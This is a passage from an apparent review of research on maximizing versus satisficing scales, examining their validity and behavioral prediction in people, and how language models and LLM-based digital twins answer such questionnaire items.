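Their own data did not support this last claim. They expected the short form's search items to correlate more strongly with a questionnaire on rational decision-making than other maximizing measures did, but the items did not. Other studies give the claim more support. Turner and colleagues' search scale correlated at .62 with an analytical decision style, and Cheek and Goebel found a correlation of .60 between the same scale and a rational style. The two-item search score in Cheek and Goebel's study correlated at only .12, so the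 result again depends on which items are used. Many of Turner and colleagues' search items are about taking time and considering options carefully, which a prudent satisficer might also do.

Cheek and Schwartz reply that the overlap is a reason to keep search. The economic theory that Simon criticized held that the rational way to choose was to go through all the alternatives, and he contrasted this behavior with satisficing.

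In one proposed two-component model, a maximizer has the goal of choosing the best option and pursues it by seeking out and comparing alternatives. Both components are necessary. A shopper who wants the best camera and buys the one a consumer magazine ranks first has the goal but is not a maximizer, because the magazine's reviewers did the comparing.

Cheek and Schwartz also distinguish wanting the best from having high standards. Suppose one seller will not accept less than $500,000 for a house, and another wants the highest offer anyone will make. The best offer is $475,000. The second seller, a maximizer, takes it. The first takes the house off the market but is still a satisficer, because an offer of $500,000 would have ended the search. The satisficer has the higher standard in this example. Maximizers differ from satisficers in that they may keep looking after they find an acceptable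 option.

If so, an item such as "I have the highest standards for myself" does not distinguish the two sellers. Cheek and Schwartz nevertheless recommended the seven-item Maximizing Tendency Scale as the best available measure of the goal, and tentatively recommended Turner and colleagues' scale as a measure of search. Cheek and Goebel's second study gives some reason to doubt the first recommendation. They expected the seven-item scale to correlate more strongly with perfectionism than with "excellentism" (striving for high quality without needing perfection), but the correlations were .50 with perfectionism and .59 with excellentism. The scale may partly measure the standards of demanding satisficers.

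The two recommended scales correlated at .44 and .45 in Cheek and Goebel's studies. People who want the best therefore tend to search more, but many have one tendency without the other, which is consistent with the model.

Some researchers took the model to imply an interaction, in which the effect of search depends on the goal. For example, searching might lead to regret mainly in people who are looking for the best. They mostly failed to find this interaction in studies presented at conferences. This is evidence against a strong version of the model, in which combining the goal with search has effects of its own. It is weaker evidence against the model as a definition, since maximizing could require both components even if their effects simply add up. But in that case, a researcher can report the two scores separately and has little need to decide who counts as a true maximizer.

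### Is satisficing the opposite of maximizing?

Most of these scales treat a low score as a sign of satisficing. Nenkov and colleagues, who included Schwartz, came to doubt this. They pointed out that a restaurant customer could order the same dish as last time, take a companion's recommendation or copy someone at another table. These customers might all get a low score for search, but they are neither searching for the best dish nor checking dishes against a threshold.

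Turner and colleagues tested the assumption that satisficing is the opposite of maximizing by writing items for satisficing itself. If the assumption were right, the two would have a strong negative correlation. Satisficing instead had a correlation of .28 with their search scale and .08 with their difficulty scale. Among 180 students in another sample, it had correlations of .12 with the original Maximization Scale and .24 with the Maximizing Tendency Scale. People who scored high on satisficing also tended to be happier (.44) and more confident in their abilities (.45). The researchers concluded that satisficing is a separate trait and warned against adding their three scales together.

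However, Cheek and Schwartz question whether the items measure satisficing. A committed maximizer could agree with items such as "All decisions have pros and cons" and "I accept that life often has uncertainty." Turner and colleagues' item statistics suggest that the statements are very easy to agree with. On nine of the ten, a person 1.2 standard deviations below average on the trait would still be more likely than not to choose one of the top two answers. Agreeing also raises the score on nearly all the items across the three scales, so a habit of agreeing with statements would push the correlations upward and could hide a negative relationship.

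Misuraca and colleagues' inventory comes closer to Simon's idea with the statement "In choosing between alternatives, I stop at the first that works for me." Cheek and Schwartz consider the four-item scale that contains it the most suitable measure of satisficing. They are less convinced by the inventory's other satisficing scale, which is about spending the time needed to find a satisfactory option. Maximizers also spend that time, but only the best option satisfies them. So although Turner and colleagues showed that their satisficing scale is not the reverse of a maximizing scale, whether satisficing itself is the reverse of maximizing is still an open question.

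### Maximizing in some areas of life

All of these scales rest on the assumption that people who maximize in one kind of decision tend to do so in others. Zhu, Wang and Xie (2022), in *Maximize when valuable*, tested this with a 29-item questionnaire about clothing, food, health, travel, relationships and study. Among 315 students, the correlations between areas averaged .44, ranging from .18 for food and study to .68 for clothing and travel. Study had an average correlation of only .29 with the other five areas.

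Zhu and colleagues think that people maximize where they care about the result and put in less effort elsewhere. In a second study, 162 students rated how much they valued clothing and their coursework. Students who valued clothing more also maximized more when choosing clothes (r = .74), but hardly more in their coursework (r = .12). Those who valued their coursework more also maximized more in it (r = .79), but hardly more when choosing clothes (r = .14).

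A third study compared maximizing in travel and in studying among 106 students. Most of those who valued one area more said they maximize more in that area (38 of 56 for travel and 24 of 38 for studying). The study also included a behavioral measure for each area, and both measures correlated modestly with the questionnaire.

The very high correlations in the second study probably exaggerate the effect of value. A student who says that good grades are important and take a lot of effort is already close to saying that they maximize in their studies, and both sets of answers came from the same questionnaire. The researchers also didn't change how much anyone valued anything, so the effect may run the other way, with people coming to value the things they have put effort into choosing.

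These results still support a general tendency to maximize, but a weaker one. All the correlations between areas were positive, and when Zhu and colleagues fitted a statistical model with one general factor alongside the six specific ones, the general factor still mattered. With an average correlation of .44, a score averaged over all six areas would have a reliability of about .83, making it a fairly consistent measure of how much a person maximizes overall. But it would be a poor guide to any single area, since scores in one area account on average for only about 19% of the variation in another.

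Most items in the original scale and the short form concern particular activities, so a person may get a low search score because they don't care what is on the radio. General statements such as "I never settle" avoid this problem but leave respondents to decide which choices to think about. Schwartz has described himself as a maximizer about food but not about shopping or investments, and it is not obvious how he should answer. Researchers interested in one kind of decision may do better to ask about it directly. Mikkelson and Pauley did this in 2013 with a maximizing scale for romantic relationships, which was better than the general scale at predicting how people's relationships were going.

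## Do people's scores predict how they choose?

People's maximization scores are only weakly related to how they choose, and the strength of the relationship depends on which items make up the score and which behavior is measured. The evidence in this section is directly about maximization items, but it comes from people, not language models. Much of it is also indirect evidence of behavior, because many studies rely on a second self-report, such as a remembered purchase or a salary entered in a survey. Only a few studies compared people's scores with searches or choices that researchers observed.

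### Choosing between two unfamiliar options

Harman, Weinhardt and Gonzalez (2018) ran the most direct test in *Maximizing Scales Do Not Reliably Predict Maximizing Behavior in Decisions from Experience*. They studied decisions in which people learn what the options pay by trying them rather than reading a description. In a repeated-choice task, participants chose repeatedly between two unlabeled options, and every choice counted. In a sampling task, they could try both options as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted. Participants also filled in three prominent maximization scales.

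People maximized to different degrees in both tasks and with different sets of payoffs, but none of the three scales predicted these differences. Harman and colleagues concluded that the scales measure something other than the maximizing people do in these tasks.

*Taking risks for the best* (Qiu, Bai and Lu, 2020) describes maximizing as choosing the option with the higher expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A 50% chance of $10 has an expected value of $5, so by this standard a maximizer prefers it to a certain $4. This is close to what economists mean by the word, but most of the questionnaire items are about something else.

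The two senses can conflict in the repeated-choice task. Suppose one option gives 10 points on average and the other 8, and two players have both worked out which is better. One player chooses the better option every time from then on. The other goes back to the worse option every fifth time, in case it has improved, and so loses an average of 0.4 points per choice. Like someone who keeps checking other radio stations, the second player would probably score higher on the search items, but maximizes less by the standard of the task.

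In a 2010 study by Polman, participants played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which they draw cards from four decks without knowing what each deck pays. *Maximizing as a predictor of job satisfaction and performance* (Giacopelli, Simpson and colleagues, 2013) reports that people with high scores on the original Maximization Scale switched between decks more often and therefore drew more cards from the bad decks. The scores were related to observed behavior, but the high scorers searched more and chose worse. Polman also found that maximizers reported more good life events as well as more bad ones, which would make sense if they try more things.

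### Do high scorers search more?

*Studies of the dimensionality, correlates, and meaning of measures of the maximizing tendency* (Rim, Turner and colleagues, 2011) measured directly how much people search before choosing. In the study, 140 students at Ohio State University played a game with five pairs of card decks. For each pair, students could draw as many practice cards as they liked from either deck before choosing one to play for points. Practice draws took time but carried no other penalty, and students whose point totals were in the top 5% would receive $50. The researchers expected maximizers to draw more practice cards.

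The analysis covered 124 students, who drew about 15 cards per pair. The number of draws correlated with scores on the search items (r = .32) and the difficulty items (.28). It did not correlate significantly with scores on the standards items (.09) or the Maximizing Tendency Scale (.05), which mostly measures the desire for the best. Search and difficulty each still predicted the number of draws when the researchers analyzed all four scores together.

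Everyone in this study played the same game, and Rim and colleagues didn't alter anyone's tendency to maximize, although they call the study an experimental manipulation. The results are therefore correlations and can't show that a wish to search made students draw more cards. The study is still better evidence than most because the researchers observed the draws directly.

The students answered the questionnaire after the game, so those who had just clicked through 30 cards may have rated themselves as keener searchers. The effect was probably modest, because the search items are about things like television, radio and jobs. The researchers also excluded 16 students who drew less than one card per deck. These students were presumably the quickest to settle, and it is hard to know how including them would change the correlations.

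Even so, .32 is a respectable correlation between a questionnaire and a laboratory task. It is much higher than the .12 that Schwartz and colleagues found between the total score and the number of products shoppers remembered considering. With 124 people, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .15 to .47.

The correlation with the difficulty items is harder to interpret because, as Cheek and Goebel showed, these items measure much the same thing as indecisiveness. An indecisive student may keep drawing cards because they have trouble deciding to stop, even if they don't care about finding the better deck. So the number of draws is an imperfect measure of maximizing, as stopping early was for the three choosers in the eight-option example.

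*Maximization delays decision-making in acute care nursing* raises the same problem in a more realistic setting. The researchers presented acute care nurses with decisions from their usual work and from outside it. They treat slower decisions, and more frequent choices to delay or take no action, as signs of avoidance. If maximizers take longer, as the title indicates, they may be comparing the options more carefully or putting off the choice, and decision time alone can't show which.

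A better sign of maximizing is a willingness to give up resources, such as time, for more options. In *The Maximization Paradox*, Dar-Nimrod, Rawn and colleagues (2009) found that maximizers were more willing than satisficers to make this sacrifice. In two of their studies, maximizers who made it were less satisfied with what they chose than either satisficers or maximizers who picked from a small set. Satisfaction was self-reported, but the trade-off is close to maximizing as Cheek and Schwartz define it.

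### Salaries and job performance

The best-known evidence that maximizers get better results comes from *Doing Better but Feeling Worse: Looking for the "Best" Job Undermines Satisfaction* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006), which followed students from 11 American colleges and universities through their final year as they looked for their first jobs. In November 2001, 548 students answered 11 items from the Maximization Scale. They completed further surveys in February and May, and those who had accepted a job reported their salary.

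When the researchers divided the students at the median score, the maximizers reported an average starting salary of $44,515 and the satisficers $37,085. The maximizers' average was 20% higher, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Unlike most results from laboratory and questionnaire studies of maximizing, this is a difference people would notice in their own lives.

The $7,430 figure doesn't account for differences in background. Men and students at highly ranked universities tended to score slightly higher on maximizing, and both groups might have earned more anyway. After adjusting for these characteristics, along with age, major and grades, Iyengar and colleagues found that each additional point on the nine-point scale went with $2,630 more in salary (β = .20). The published figures imply that the two halves of the sample differed by roughly 1.7 points, so the adjusted gap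 is about $4,500. The salary analysis also covers only about a quarter of the original students.

More searching may not explain why the maximizers earned more. At universities outside the top 15, the median maximizer expected to apply for 20 jobs and the median satisficer for 10. At the top 15, both expected to apply for 30. Maximizers did not report significantly more interviews or offers. The researchers found that maximizers relied more on outside sources, such as career services, published rankings, family and comparisons with other students, and that this partly explained their higher salaries.

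A higher salary also doesn't have to mean a better decision. Maximizers were less satisfied with the jobs they accepted, averaging 7.02 on a nine-point scale compared with 7.58 for satisficers. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2007), in *Maximizers versus satisficers*, suggest that people who try to maximize may concentrate on a feature that is easy to compare, such as salary, and neglect others that affect how much they like the job. This would explain both the higher salaries and the lower satisfaction. But a person can also be satisfied with a worse job, so we can't tell from the satisfaction ratings which group chose better.

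Giacopelli and colleagues looked for similar effects in 237 full-time American workers recruited online. The workers filled in three maximization scales. Three weeks later, they reported their own income, job satisfaction, intention to quit and job performance, such as how often they completed their assigned duties.

| Score | Job satisfaction | Intention to quit | Performance | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
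| Original scale, 13 items | −.16 | .10 | −.13 | .04 |
| Maximizing Tendency Scale | .20 | −.17 | .10 | .15 |
| Short form, search | −.08 | .11 | −.08 | .03 |
| Short form, difficulty | −.21 | .10 | −.14 | −.01 |
| Short form, standards | .28 | −.16 | .22 | .15 |

Scores on the original scale had almost no relationship with workers' income in this study (.04), although graduates with higher scores had tended to get higher starting salaries. The studies measured different things, since a starting salary comes from one job search and a worker's income from years of decisions and events. Still, someone who knew only the result for graduates would have expected a stronger relationship.

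People who said they had high standards also reported doing their jobs better (r = .22), but this may have little to do with maximizing. They also rated themselves as more conscientious (.44), and conscientious workers reported better performance (.40). Among equally conscientious people, the correlation between standards and performance falls to about .05, calculated from these figures. The same adjustment reduces the correlation between standards and job satisfaction from .28 to about .07.

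Giacopelli and colleagues also compared maximizing with conscientiousness and with how positively people evaluate themselves. The original maximization scale accounted for only 2% of the variation in job satisfaction that all their predictors together explained, compared with 28% for conscientiousness and 36% for self-evaluation. An employer who already uses more familiar personality questionnaires would therefore learn little more from the maximization score.

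### What people say they did, or would do

Diab and colleagues argued that their Maximizing Tendency Scale predicted behavior better than the original scale. But their measures of behavior were also self-reports, in which 191 students recalled how much effort they had put into finding the best option in past decisions, such as choosing a college, a car or an apartment. These reports correlated at .21 with the new scale and .08 with the original.

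The difference between the two correlations is suggestive but could be due to chance (p is about .08, after accounting for the overlap between the scales).

The students also said what they would be most and least likely to do in five imagined situations. In one, they need clothes for an event that weekend, and the first store has something that fits, that they like and that they can afford. They can buy it and feel satisfied, buy it and later wonder whether they chose well, or look in more stores. Scores on the new scale correlated at .14 to .32 with answers to the five situations, and scores on the original scale correlated at .09 to .24.

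These dilemmas describe maximizing better than most laboratory tasks do, because in each one a person has an acceptable option and must decide whether to keep looking. But a person who says they never settle has an obvious reason to say they would visit another store, whether or not they actually would.

Parker and colleagues used both observed and reported outcomes. They gave a varied group of adults from the Pittsburgh area the original scale and six sets of decision problems. One set tested whether people rated ground beef the same when it was labeled "20% fat" as when it was labeled "80% lean." Others tested whether people could ignore money they had already spent, apply a stated rule for choosing, or judge how much they knew. People with higher maximization scores tended to do worse on these problems (r = −.21).

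The same people reported whether they had experienced any of 41 bad outcomes, ranging from locking themselves out to spending a night in jail. High scorers reported worse outcomes overall (r = −.26). After the researchers adjusted for other decision-making styles and characteristics such as education, both relationships weakened, to −.12 for the decision problems and −.16 for bad outcomes.

These problems test how well someone reasons about a decision. A person may lack that skill and still strongly want the best option, so doing poorly on the problems isn't the same as failing to maximize. But the results are evidence against treating a high maximizing score as a sign that someone is closer to the economist's ideal chooser.

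Parker and colleagues also found that high scorers were more likely to say that they avoid decisions (r = .37), as one might expect from the difficulty items. High scorers were also more likely to say that they decide spontaneously (.31), and no more likely to say that they decide in a logical and systematic way. The researchers had predicted that they would be less spontaneous and more systematic. If maximizers compare alternatives carefully, at least some people who score high on the original scale are not maximizers.

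### Maximizing and taking risks

In a risky choice, "the best option" can mean the one with the highest expected value or the one with the best possible outcome. Qiu and colleagues draw this distinction and illustrate it with an example from a 2013 study by Jain and colleagues. One option paid $40 with a probability of .30 and $32 otherwise, while the other paid $77 with a probability of .30 and $2 otherwise. The first has the higher expected value ($34.40 versus $24.50), but the second has the higher possible payoff.

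Qiu and colleagues proposed that nearly everyone, whatever their maximizing score, prefers the option with the higher expected value when the difference is clear. They suggested that when the expected values are close, maximizers take the riskier option because it has the better possible outcome. If this is right, it could explain why Polman found more risk-taking among maximizers while Jain and colleagues found no relationship.

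Four online studies tested this using the original Maximization Scale. Maximizing scores correlated strongly with agreement with general statements about enjoying or accepting risk (r = .63, 281 people). The correlation was much weaker for particular choices, at .14 among 472 people choosing between two responses to a disease outbreak and .21 among 318 people choosing between draws for shopping vouchers. The options in each choice had equal expected values, and all the choices were hypothetical.

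The difference between attitudes and choices probably doesn't explain the whole drop from .63 to about .2. The search and difficulty scores correlated at .65 in the study of general attitudes, but only at .33 to .38 in the other three studies. We would expect the higher correlation if some respondents agreed, or disagreed, with nearly everything. That habit would also have inflated the correlation between maximizing and the risk questionnaire, which used agreement items too.

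The fourth study, with 914 people, tested the proposal by varying whether the two options had equal expected values. As predicted, maximizing was related to risk-taking only when the expected values were equal. Even then, it explained just 1.5% of the variation in people's preferences. When the researchers left out the difficulty items and kept only those about searching and wanting the best, the effect of maximizing no longer differed significantly between the two conditions. So the study provides little support for the idea that the desire for the best makes people take risks.

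Their explanation doesn't fully account for Harman and colleagues' result either. People in those experiments differed in how much they maximized, whereas if everyone had picked the option with the higher expected value, there would have been no differences to predict. Participants also had to learn the payoffs by trying the options, so the better one was probably less obvious than in a written problem.

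### Bad scales or a poor test?

One explanation for these weak results is that the scales are bad. Misuraca and Fasolo (2017), in *Maximizing versus satisficing in the digital age*, argue that the existing scales produce conflicting results and cannot describe how people search on apps, phones and tablets. They want researchers to agree on what maximizing is before writing new scales. A person who compares 200 hotels on a website in ten minutes may be a maximizer or may just have a good search filter, and a questionnaire item about television channels does little to distinguish the two.

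Combining different tendencies in one score also makes prediction harder. *When Choice Is A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) reports five studies with 1,479 people in which wanting the best and searching widely were associated with opposite experiences of choice. When two parts of a scale are related to an outcome in opposite directions, the total score can show little relationship to it. This can't fully explain Harman and colleagues' result, though. If the three groups of items varied about equally in Rim and colleagues' study, the total score on the original scale would have correlated with practice draws at roughly .35.

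The other explanation is that the tests are too narrow. A maximization scale is supposed to measure a tendency that appears in many decisions, but a card game is one unusual situation that some participants may not care about. Zhu and colleagues found that people maximize mainly where they value the result, so how people play a game for course credit may reveal little about how they choose a home.

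Diab and colleagues' five dilemmas show that testing a scale against a single choice can understate how well it predicts choices. Answers to any two of the dilemmas correlated at only about .16 on average, so a student's answer to one was a poor guide to their answers to the others. The new scale's correlation with single dilemmas averaged .23. Based on a calculation from the published correlations, its correlation with all five combined would be about .40. For the original scale, the figure rises from .15 to .27. Both scales are unchanged in this calculation, and their correlations rise because five dilemmas are a broader test than one.

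Noise in the task can similarly hide a relationship, so one null result in a laboratory task is not strong evidence that there is no relationship.

But noise doesn't explain why some items worked better than others in the same study. Rim and colleagues compared all the scores with the same card draws, so any noise in the task affected every score. If reliability were the main problem, the Maximizing Tendency Scale should have predicted the draws better than the search items did, because it was more reliable in their data (an alpha of .80 compared with .65). It predicted them worse, by a margin that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p about .01). The content of the items made the difference, and people's statements about searching were a better guide to how much they searched than their statements about wanting the best.

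A defender of the standards items could argue that wanting the best affects important decisions rather than card games. Diab and colleagues' results on cars, colleges and apartments fit this argument, but they rely on participants' memories. The argument would be more convincing if someone had observed people making those decisions.

The choice of outcome measure may matter even more than the noise. Searching more gives people better information but can improve their choices only slightly. Suppose two decks differ in average payoff by 0.3 standard deviations, and a player draws cards evenly from both, then picks the deck with the higher average. The player will be right about 72% of the time after drawing 15 cards in total and about 79% of the time after drawing 30. If every maximizer drew 30 cards and every satisficer drew 15, the correlation between being a maximizer and making the right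 choice would still be less than .10 for a single pair of decks. Harman and colleagues' finding is good evidence that the scales don't identify people who choose the better-paying option, but high scorers could search twice as much as everyone else and still produce nearly the same result.

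## What happens when a language model answers maximization items?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given a maximization scale to a language model answering as itself and compared the score with how the model searches. The closest use of the items is in research on digital twins, where a model plays a real person who has filled in a maximization scale. The closest test of how models describe themselves used a questionnaire about thinking styles. For now, any interpretation of a model's answers to maximization items has to start from the items themselves.

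### Items about a life the model doesn't have

About eight of the 13 items on the original scale describe things a model doesn't do, such as listening to the car radio, watching television, buying clothes or choosing a gift for a friend. The response scale has no "does not apply" option, which would be the honest answer to these items.

A model that has to give a number for an item about changing radio stations can answer in several ways. It can take the item literally and completely disagree, because it never changes the station. It can choose the midpoint to avoid answering. It can answer as a typical person would, since it learned from text that people wrote. Or it can treat the radio as an analogy and answer about whether it keeps looking once it has something acceptable. Only the last answer would be about the model's own searching, and the number alone doesn't show which approach the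 model took.

The way a model answers can change its score a great deal. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a six-item form of the scale to 2,058 Americans, who rated each statement from 1 to 5. Their average score was 3.17 (SD 0.65). The items came from Nenkov and colleagues' short form, but with one about finding clothes in place of the one about renting videos. The table shows how a model would compare with these people under four invented patterns of answering.

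| How the model answers | Radio, job | Gift, clothes | Standards | Score | Compared with people's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with what doesn't apply, agrees about standards | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 2.33 | 1.3 SD below |
| Midpoint for everything | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3.00 | 0.3 SD below |
| Midpoint for what doesn't apply, agrees about standards | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 3.67 | 0.8 SD above |
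| Agrees with everything | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5.00 | 2.8 SD above |

The models in the first and third rows give the same answers about their standards and may search in exactly the same way. Their scores differ by two standard deviations only because one treats "doesn't apply" as disagreement and the other treats it as neutral. Every item counts agreement as maximizing, so a model that truthfully disagrees with items that don't apply to it, such as one about listening to the radio, looks like a satisficer.

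The item about jobs states that however satisfied the respondent is, "it's only right for me to be on the lookout for better opportunities." This is partly a claim about what is right, so a model could have a view on it without having a job. A developer might prefer an assistant that doesn't claim to be looking for something better than its present work, so a low answer could reflect training on that point rather than a tendency not to search for better options.

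Researchers could rewrite the items, as they already have for people. *Decision Making of Maximizers and Satisficers Based on Collaborative Explanations* (2018) used a six-item form that included the statement "Booking a hotel is really difficult." The form had an alpha of .53, and its two search items had one of .30, so more familiar wording doesn't make such a short scale reliable. For a model, the radio item might become "When I have found a source that answers a question, I often check others to see if there is a better one." A model with a search tool can do this, and a researcher can check whether it does. But people's scores would no longer be a fair comparison, because people answered the original item about radios.

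*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) is a precedent for adapting a human questionnaire in this way. It adapted a 42-item scale of psychological well-being, which covers topics such as purpose in life and relations with others. Two aims of the experiment were to find out whether the scale could be meaningfully applied to language models at all and to compare its robustness with that of behavioral tests.

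### Items about standards and difficulty

A model can answer "I never settle for second best" because the item doesn't depend on owning a car or clothes. But the statement invites agreement, since it sounds like a virtue and companies train assistants to care about the quality of their work. Agreement could be an accurate report that the model keeps improving its drafts after they are good enough. It could also be a statement of an ideal, or a repetition of a phrase that appeared many times in the advertisements and job applications in its training data.

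The word "never" causes a further problem because the user usually decides how good the result must be. A good assistant stops at the first suitable flight when a user asks for any flight under $400, but keeps looking when a user asks for the cheapest one available. Because it satisfices or maximizes depending on the request, no single rating from 1 to 7 describes it well. The item makes more sense for tasks where the user hasn't said when to stop.

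Even a sincere answer may be a poor guide to how much a model searches, because people's scores on the standards items hardly predicted how much they searched in Rim and colleagues' card game.

The original scale's item about imagining all the possibilities is easier to check, because if a model writes out its reasoning, a reader can see whether it lists such possibilities. The written reasoning may not include everything that affected the model's choice, however.

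The difficulty items are about a feeling. When a person agrees with "I often find it difficult to shop for a gift for a friend," we assume that choosing gifts is a strain for them. From a model, the same answer could mean that it often gets such tasks wrong, that it produces a lot of reasoning before choosing, or that it suggests a different gift every time someone asks. The answer could also just reflect training data in which people find gifts hard to choose. Researchers can measure the first three, but nobody knows how to determine whether there is any feeling behind the answer.

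A model may also answer that nothing is difficult for it, which would lower its total score regardless of how widely it searches. Even an accurate answer about difficulty would measure what Cheek and Goebel consider a different trait, indecisiveness.

### Digital twins and the maximization scale

Toubia and colleagues collected their data in early 2025 over four waves of surveys, which took each person almost two and a half hours in total. They turned most of the answers, including those to the six maximization items, into a written profile of each person and instructed a model to answer new questions as if it were that person. The questions they held back to test the model came from 16 classic experiments on judgment and a study of product pricing, so the model never had to answer the maximization items itself.

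Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, report how people's maximization scores in this dataset relate to the Big Five, the five broad traits that most personality questionnaires measure. The correlation with neuroticism was .144, and the correlation with extraversion was −.025, which is indistinguishable from zero. The neuroticism correlation is close to the .16 in the original 2002 study, but this sample is large enough to rule out a true correlation of zero, with a plausible range of about .10 to .19. The relationship is still very weak, since neuroticism accounts for about 2% of the variation in maximization scores.

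Toubia and colleagues built twins with GPT-4.1-mini that answered the held-back questions with 71.7% accuracy. Random guessing would have scored 59.2%, and people who answered the same questions again at least about two weeks later matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. The twins' accuracy was therefore a little over halfway between guessing and people's consistency with themselves.

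These accuracy figures can be misleadingly high because a near miss earns most of the credit. Suppose half the people in a group answer 2 on a five-point item and half answer 4. A twin that always answers 3 is off by one point on a scale four points wide, so it is 75% accurate for everybody even though it doesn't distinguish between the two halves of the group.

Zhang and Ma looked for this problem by testing six other models on the same people. Accuracy was again around 70% (67.8% to 72.0%). But when they compared the twins' answers with the corresponding people's answers one question at a time, the correlations were mostly below .30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. The twins did better when the researchers compared each person's pattern of answers across questions with that of their twin, with correlations averaging between .24 and .42, depending on the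 model. A twin can do fairly well on this second test by giving high ratings to the questions that nearly everyone rates highly, so the first test is the relevant one for finding out which people are maximizers.

### What the maximization results for twins show

The supplementary tables of the same study list correlations between the twins' Big Five traits and maximization. The twins answered only a 44-item Big Five questionnaire in this part of the study, so they have no maximization scores of their own. The correlations appear to compare the traits the model attributed to each person with the maximization score that person reported. The table below shows the results for the four models when they received full profiles, which included the person's other psychological measures.

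| Trait | People's own traits | Traits given by the twins, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | .144 | .130 to .152 |
| Extraversion | −.025 | .047 to .187 |
| Openness | .079 | .120 to .134 |
| Agreeableness | −.084 | −.088 to −.033 |
| Conscientiousness | −.067 | −.017 to .030 |

The models reproduced the link between maximizing and neuroticism almost exactly. They also produced a link with extraversion that people don't show, which was strongest for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (.187). The models may have treated signs of maximizing as signs of an outgoing person, or the error may come from something else in the profiles that correlates with both traits. When the models received only demographic information, the link with neuroticism disappeared (correlations between −.02 and .02).

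The twins predicted personality much better when they had relevant information. With demographics alone, their answers to individual Big Five items correlated with people's answers at only about .1. With full profiles, the correlations averaged .38 to .49. Profiles containing only demographics, the judgment tasks and the measures most closely related to each trait did nearly as well. This suggests that a Big Five profile would do little to help a model guess someone's maximization score, because none of the five traits correlates with it above .15.

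A researcher could test how well twins predict maximizing simply by removing the six maximization answers from each profile, asking the twin those questions and comparing its answers with the person's. Neither team reports doing so.

A good result on a maximization scale would still need careful interpretation. Zhang and Ma studied digital twins, which are language models prompted to answer as particular people. They tested whether each Big Five item was as strongly related to the other items for its trait in the twins' answers as in people's. In the Twin-2K-500 data, more than half of the items failed this test, so a twin and a person can get the same trait score from different combinations of answers. The maximization scale would probably do no better, since its items are less closely related to one another.

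### Twins that nearly all maximize

One of the judgment tasks seems to measure maximizing directly. Suppose a deck contains seven red cards and three black ones, and a player guesses the color of each card in ten draws, returning the card to the deck each time. The best strategy is to guess red every time, which is right 70% of the time on average. Many people instead guess red about seven times and black about three, to match the proportions in the deck, and are right only 58% of the time (.7 × .7 + .3 × .3). Psychologists call the first strategy maximizing and the second probability matching.

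In the two versions of this task, 36% and 30% of people maximized. Zhang and Ma tested six models, and with five of them every twin maximized. With the sixth, DeepSeek V4-Flash, 98% and 97% of twins maximized. Toubia and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.1-mini's twins always chose the better strategy.

This is maximizing in the economist's sense. The player doesn't have to look for alternatives or decide when to stop, so the result doesn't show that these models would score high on a maximization scale or search widely. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to search, with a different set of models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that people explored gradually, but most models kept using one solution they had found or performed surprisingly badly.

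The card-guessing result shows that a maximization score in a profile can fail to affect what the model does. Scores in the dataset ran from 1 to 5, the scale's full range, and the model could see each person's answers, but it chose the same strategy for all or nearly all of them. This is weak evidence against the scale, because people's scores might not have predicted their strategies in this task either. Harman and colleagues found no such relationship in similar tasks.

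Zhang and Ma compare the twins to *Homo economicus*, the "economic man" that Simon objected to. They point out that people take shortcuts because their time, memory and attention are limited, and that a model answering a survey question doesn't face these limits in the same way. They also suggest that post-training rewards models for giving correct answers, even when a model is told to answer as a person who would get the question wrong. Their study can't separate these explanations, and the models may also have recognized some of the problems, which are well known in psychology.

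The twins weren't consistently more rational than people, though, and how human their decisions looked depended a good deal on the model. In one scenario, a vaccine with a 5% risk of death protects against a flu that kills 10% of the people it affects. About 45% of people refuse the vaccine, compared with fewer than 10% of the twins with five of the models and 58% with DeepSeek V4-Flash. That model also reproduced 11 of the 16 effects the researchers looked for in the judgment tasks, while the others reproduced five to seven.

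Twins' answers also tend to vary too little. They were too high for people who had answered low and too low for people who had answered high. A study that used twins in place of people would probably find too few strong maximizers and strong satisficers. Raising the temperature would make the answers more varied, but Zhang and Ma note that nobody has tested whether the extra variety reflects real differences between people or noise.

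A twin's answers are about the person it is imitating, whether or not they are accurate. If a woman says she never settles for second best, her twin should say so too, and the same model should say the opposite when it plays her easygoing brother. We can't learn from either answer what the model does when it searches for a flight or fixes a bug. We learn more about the model when a twin's answers stay the same whoever it imitates, as in the card-guessing task. But even then, we can't tell whether the model has a general habit of maximizing or just knows the right answer to a familiar puzzle.

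### How models describe their own thinking

The Rational–Experiential Inventory may be the closest thing to a maximization scale that models have answered as themselves. Half of its 40 items are about analytical thinking, which the inventory calls rationality, and half are about relying on intuition. On some items, respondents rate how good they are at each kind of thinking, and on others, how much they enjoy or use it. In an informal test, five models answered the items one at a time, giving a single number from 1 to 5 for each. The percentiles below compare them with 399 university students from a study published in 1999.

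| Model | Rationality (20–100) | Percentile among students | Intuition (20–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85 | 91st | 72 |
| Grok 3 | 83 | 85th | 72 |
| GLM 4.7 | 76 | 65th | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 36th | 62 |
| OpenAI o3 | 60 | 19th | 60 |

OpenAI's o3 answered 3, the midpoint, to every item, plausibly because its training discouraged it from making claims about its own personality. But the scoring treats 3 as a real answer, and because most students rate themselves above the midpoint, o3 scores as less rational than about four-fifths of them. On the six-item maximization form, answering 3 throughout would produce a score of 3.00 and make o3 look like a fairly average person. Anyone who uses such a questionnaire on models should therefore look at the individual answers before interpreting the total.

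Claude Opus 4.5 scored in the 95th percentile on enjoying analytical thinking and in the 75th on being good at it. These results show which statements the model agrees with. The models didn't do any tasks, so the test didn't measure whether Claude Opus 4.5 thinks more analytically than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

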